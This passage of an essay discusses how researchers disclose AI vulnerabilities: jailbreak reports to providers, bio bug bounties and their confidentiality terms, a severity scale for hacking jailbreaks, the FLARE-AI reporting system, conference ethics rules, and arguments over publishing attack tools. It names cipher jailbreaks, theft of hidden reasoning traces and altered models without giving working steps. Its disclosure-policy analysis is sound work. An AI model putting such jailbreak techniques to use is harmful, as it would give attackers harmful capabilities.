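*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes one team's attempts to report a jailbreak. The team emailed a report to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again in May, but got no meaningful feedback. It found no other channel, so it wrote to individual researchers whose addresses appeared on Anthropic's papers, and one promised to pass the report on. The team also sent OpenAI a report through a web form. It is withholding its findings for now because such weaknesses are hard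 to fix.

Another team got a better response when it reported a different kind of weakness, which exposed models' hidden reasoning. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), an earlier researcher had reported the underlying problem in May, but the providers did not acknowledge any security implications. After the team sent full technical details, all the providers confirmed receipt and the attacks stopped working. The providers may have responded differently the second time because the team had demonstrated actual harm by recovering secrets from public datasets.

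Researchers who report a flaw to many companies at once tend to get mixed results. In June 2025, *Whisper Leak* (2025) notified 28 AI providers of a flaw that leaked information about users' conversations. The researchers waited until November to publish, by which time OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had fixed it. Some other providers declined to fix it, and several never replied despite repeated reminders. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) reported flaws to 67 makers of AI email assistants and related software, and 22 acknowledged the problem. The flaws were still unfixed at publication, so the paper left out the public reference numbers that would help attackers find vulnerable products.

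Some researchers don't report jailbreaks to providers at all. *ADVERSA* (2026) describes successful jailbreaks of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but the researcher told none of the companies because the general techniques were already well known. The researcher shares the exact prompts only on request, because they could help attackers. These decisions are hard to reconcile, because prompts useful enough to an attacker to keep private could also help a provider test its filters.

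### Proposals for a common reporting system

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's, so the researcher may have several reports to file. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and there was little sign that developers shared reports with competitors.

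Longpre and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI flaw reporting was neither streamlined nor compatible between organisations, and they built FLARE-AI in response. It accepts reports of any kind of flaw, including one that has not yet harmed anybody. A researcher fills in one form, with as few as six required answers, and can then send it to several developers, security agencies and databases. The system does not store the report, so it doesn't create a central collection of unfixed weaknesses that someone could steal. Only reports about child sexual abuse material bypass the form. They go to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime.

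*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would sort reports by topic, so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to all reports about one of its Llama models. The centres are still only a proposal. Several organisations have committed to receiving FLARE-AI reports, but Longpre and colleagues have yet to test whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

### Bounties and their confidentiality terms

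Companies pay for some jailbreaks, most visibly in biology. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful questions. OpenAI raised the reward for its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) from $25,000 to $50,000 in July and made the temporary programme permanent and private. Its broader Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks.

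Both biology programmes require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's participants may say the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need the company's consent to reveal a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Anthropic is allowed to publish the data they submit. The agreement for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* covered all prompts, model responses, findings and communications.

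These terms are much stricter than ordinary coordinated disclosure, which lets the researcher publish eventually. Secrecy is easy to defend while a jailbreak still works, especially one that reveals how to make a biological weapon. After a fix, the best remaining argument for secrecy is that the same idea might work on other companies' models. But that is also a reason to warn those companies, which the agreement could prevent the researcher from doing. Anyone who wants to publish should therefore read the terms before applying.

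When Anthropic brought back Fable 5, it opened a HackerOne channel for hacking-related jailbreaks and published a draft scale for rating them from 0 to 4. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to develop the scale. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easy the technique is to find.

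The severity of a jailbreak depends partly on what else is available. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe before anyone else knew about the flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would rate zero.

The last factor is how easy a technique is to find, so one that is already public gets the full score, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can get none. This is a sensible measure of immediate danger, but a company that decided what to fix first by the score alone would deal with leaked jailbreaks before the ones that researchers had reported privately. Anthropic can partly address this by raising a rating above the calculated score, for instance when a weakness will take a long time to fix.

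### What conferences require

Academic conferences can enforce their norms by rejecting papers. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the four leading conferences in the field, requires every submission for 2027 to include an ethics statement, even if it is only "None". A research ethics committee checks papers that reviewers flag. Anyone who has found a vulnerability must disclose it by the deadline for replying to reviewers, unless the chairs grant an exception. Reviewers may reject a paper for late or missing disclosure.

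The rule covers any vulnerability in a deployed system, which would seem to include a jailbreak of a hosted model, although the rules don't mention jailbreaks. An altered model fits better under a separate rule for new attack tools. Under that rule, researchers should discuss how people could use the tool for harm, but the rule doesn't forbid releasing it. Financial Cryptography and Data Security's *Ethics and Etiquette* takes or adapts its guidelines from the IEEE conference, so the same expectations apply beyond the top four conferences.

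Requirements for written ethics statements are much less settled. USENIX Security, another of the four, made an ethics section compulsory in 2025. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, report that this surprised many researchers and led to a rejection rate of over 20% in the first round, mainly because of missing sections. That figure presumably counts only papers rejected before full review, since leading conferences reject most submissions. The conference required an analysis of everyone the research might affect for 2026, according to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025). For 2027, USENIX strongly encourages an ethics section but no longer requires one.

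Some of the 20 researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed would probably welcome the change, since they warned that too many rules encourage box-ticking, such as having a language model write the ethics section. USENIX reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds, whether or not it has such a section.

USENIX is stricter about sharing materials. Every 2027 submission must explain how to get its code, data and models, or why the researchers can't provide them. If a paper is accepted, the researchers must publish whatever they can. "Adversarial risk" is a valid reason to keep something private, but they should still share it with the reviewers in confidence if possible. A team with an altered model could let reviewers test it without releasing it publicly.

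### Open publication or restricted release

Happe and Cito lean towards publishing tools built on language models, just as penetration testers have long published general tools that automate one kind of attack. They would report specific software flaws privately first. They also quote Zhang and colleagues, who argue that withholding code can make a result impossible to reproduce and prevents others from building on it.

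Publication also puts pressure on companies. In the early 2000s, some software makers delayed fixes or threatened to sue the people who reported flaws, and researchers responded by publishing without warning the companies first. The providers that ignored the reports about *Whisper Leak* had little reason to act while only the researchers knew about the flaw. Publication at least let their customers decide whether to leave.

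Fang and colleagues, also in Happe and Cito's sample, took the opposite view. They described a system that attacks websites but withheld the detailed steps because they believed the risks of a public release outweighed the benefits. Lent and colleagues cite a finding that attackers used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities against victims within a day of disclosure. They argue that defenders, who have less time than attackers, therefore need working code from researchers. But the finding is also a strong argument for waiting until a patch exists, and for many weaknesses in open-weight models, no patch will ever reach the copies people have already downloaded.

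The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of material. Publishing the code that runs an experiment lets others check the method, and usually gives an attacker little that a competent programmer couldn't write. Prompts that defeat a current hosted model are more dangerous, but only until the provider fixes the weakness, so a team can delay releasing them. The case for restricting release is strongest for altered models, because they stay useful to attackers indefinitely. It is also strong for working malware, and the PromptLock confusion showed that researchers should tell antivirus companies about a sample before the companies find it themselves.

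When researchers release materials only on request, they decide who is trustworthy and can turn away a critic. They also change jobs and stop answering email. A conference committee or a coordination centre would be a better custodian because it has less interest in protecting the result. USENIX already checks that promised materials are available, but only those that researchers make public.
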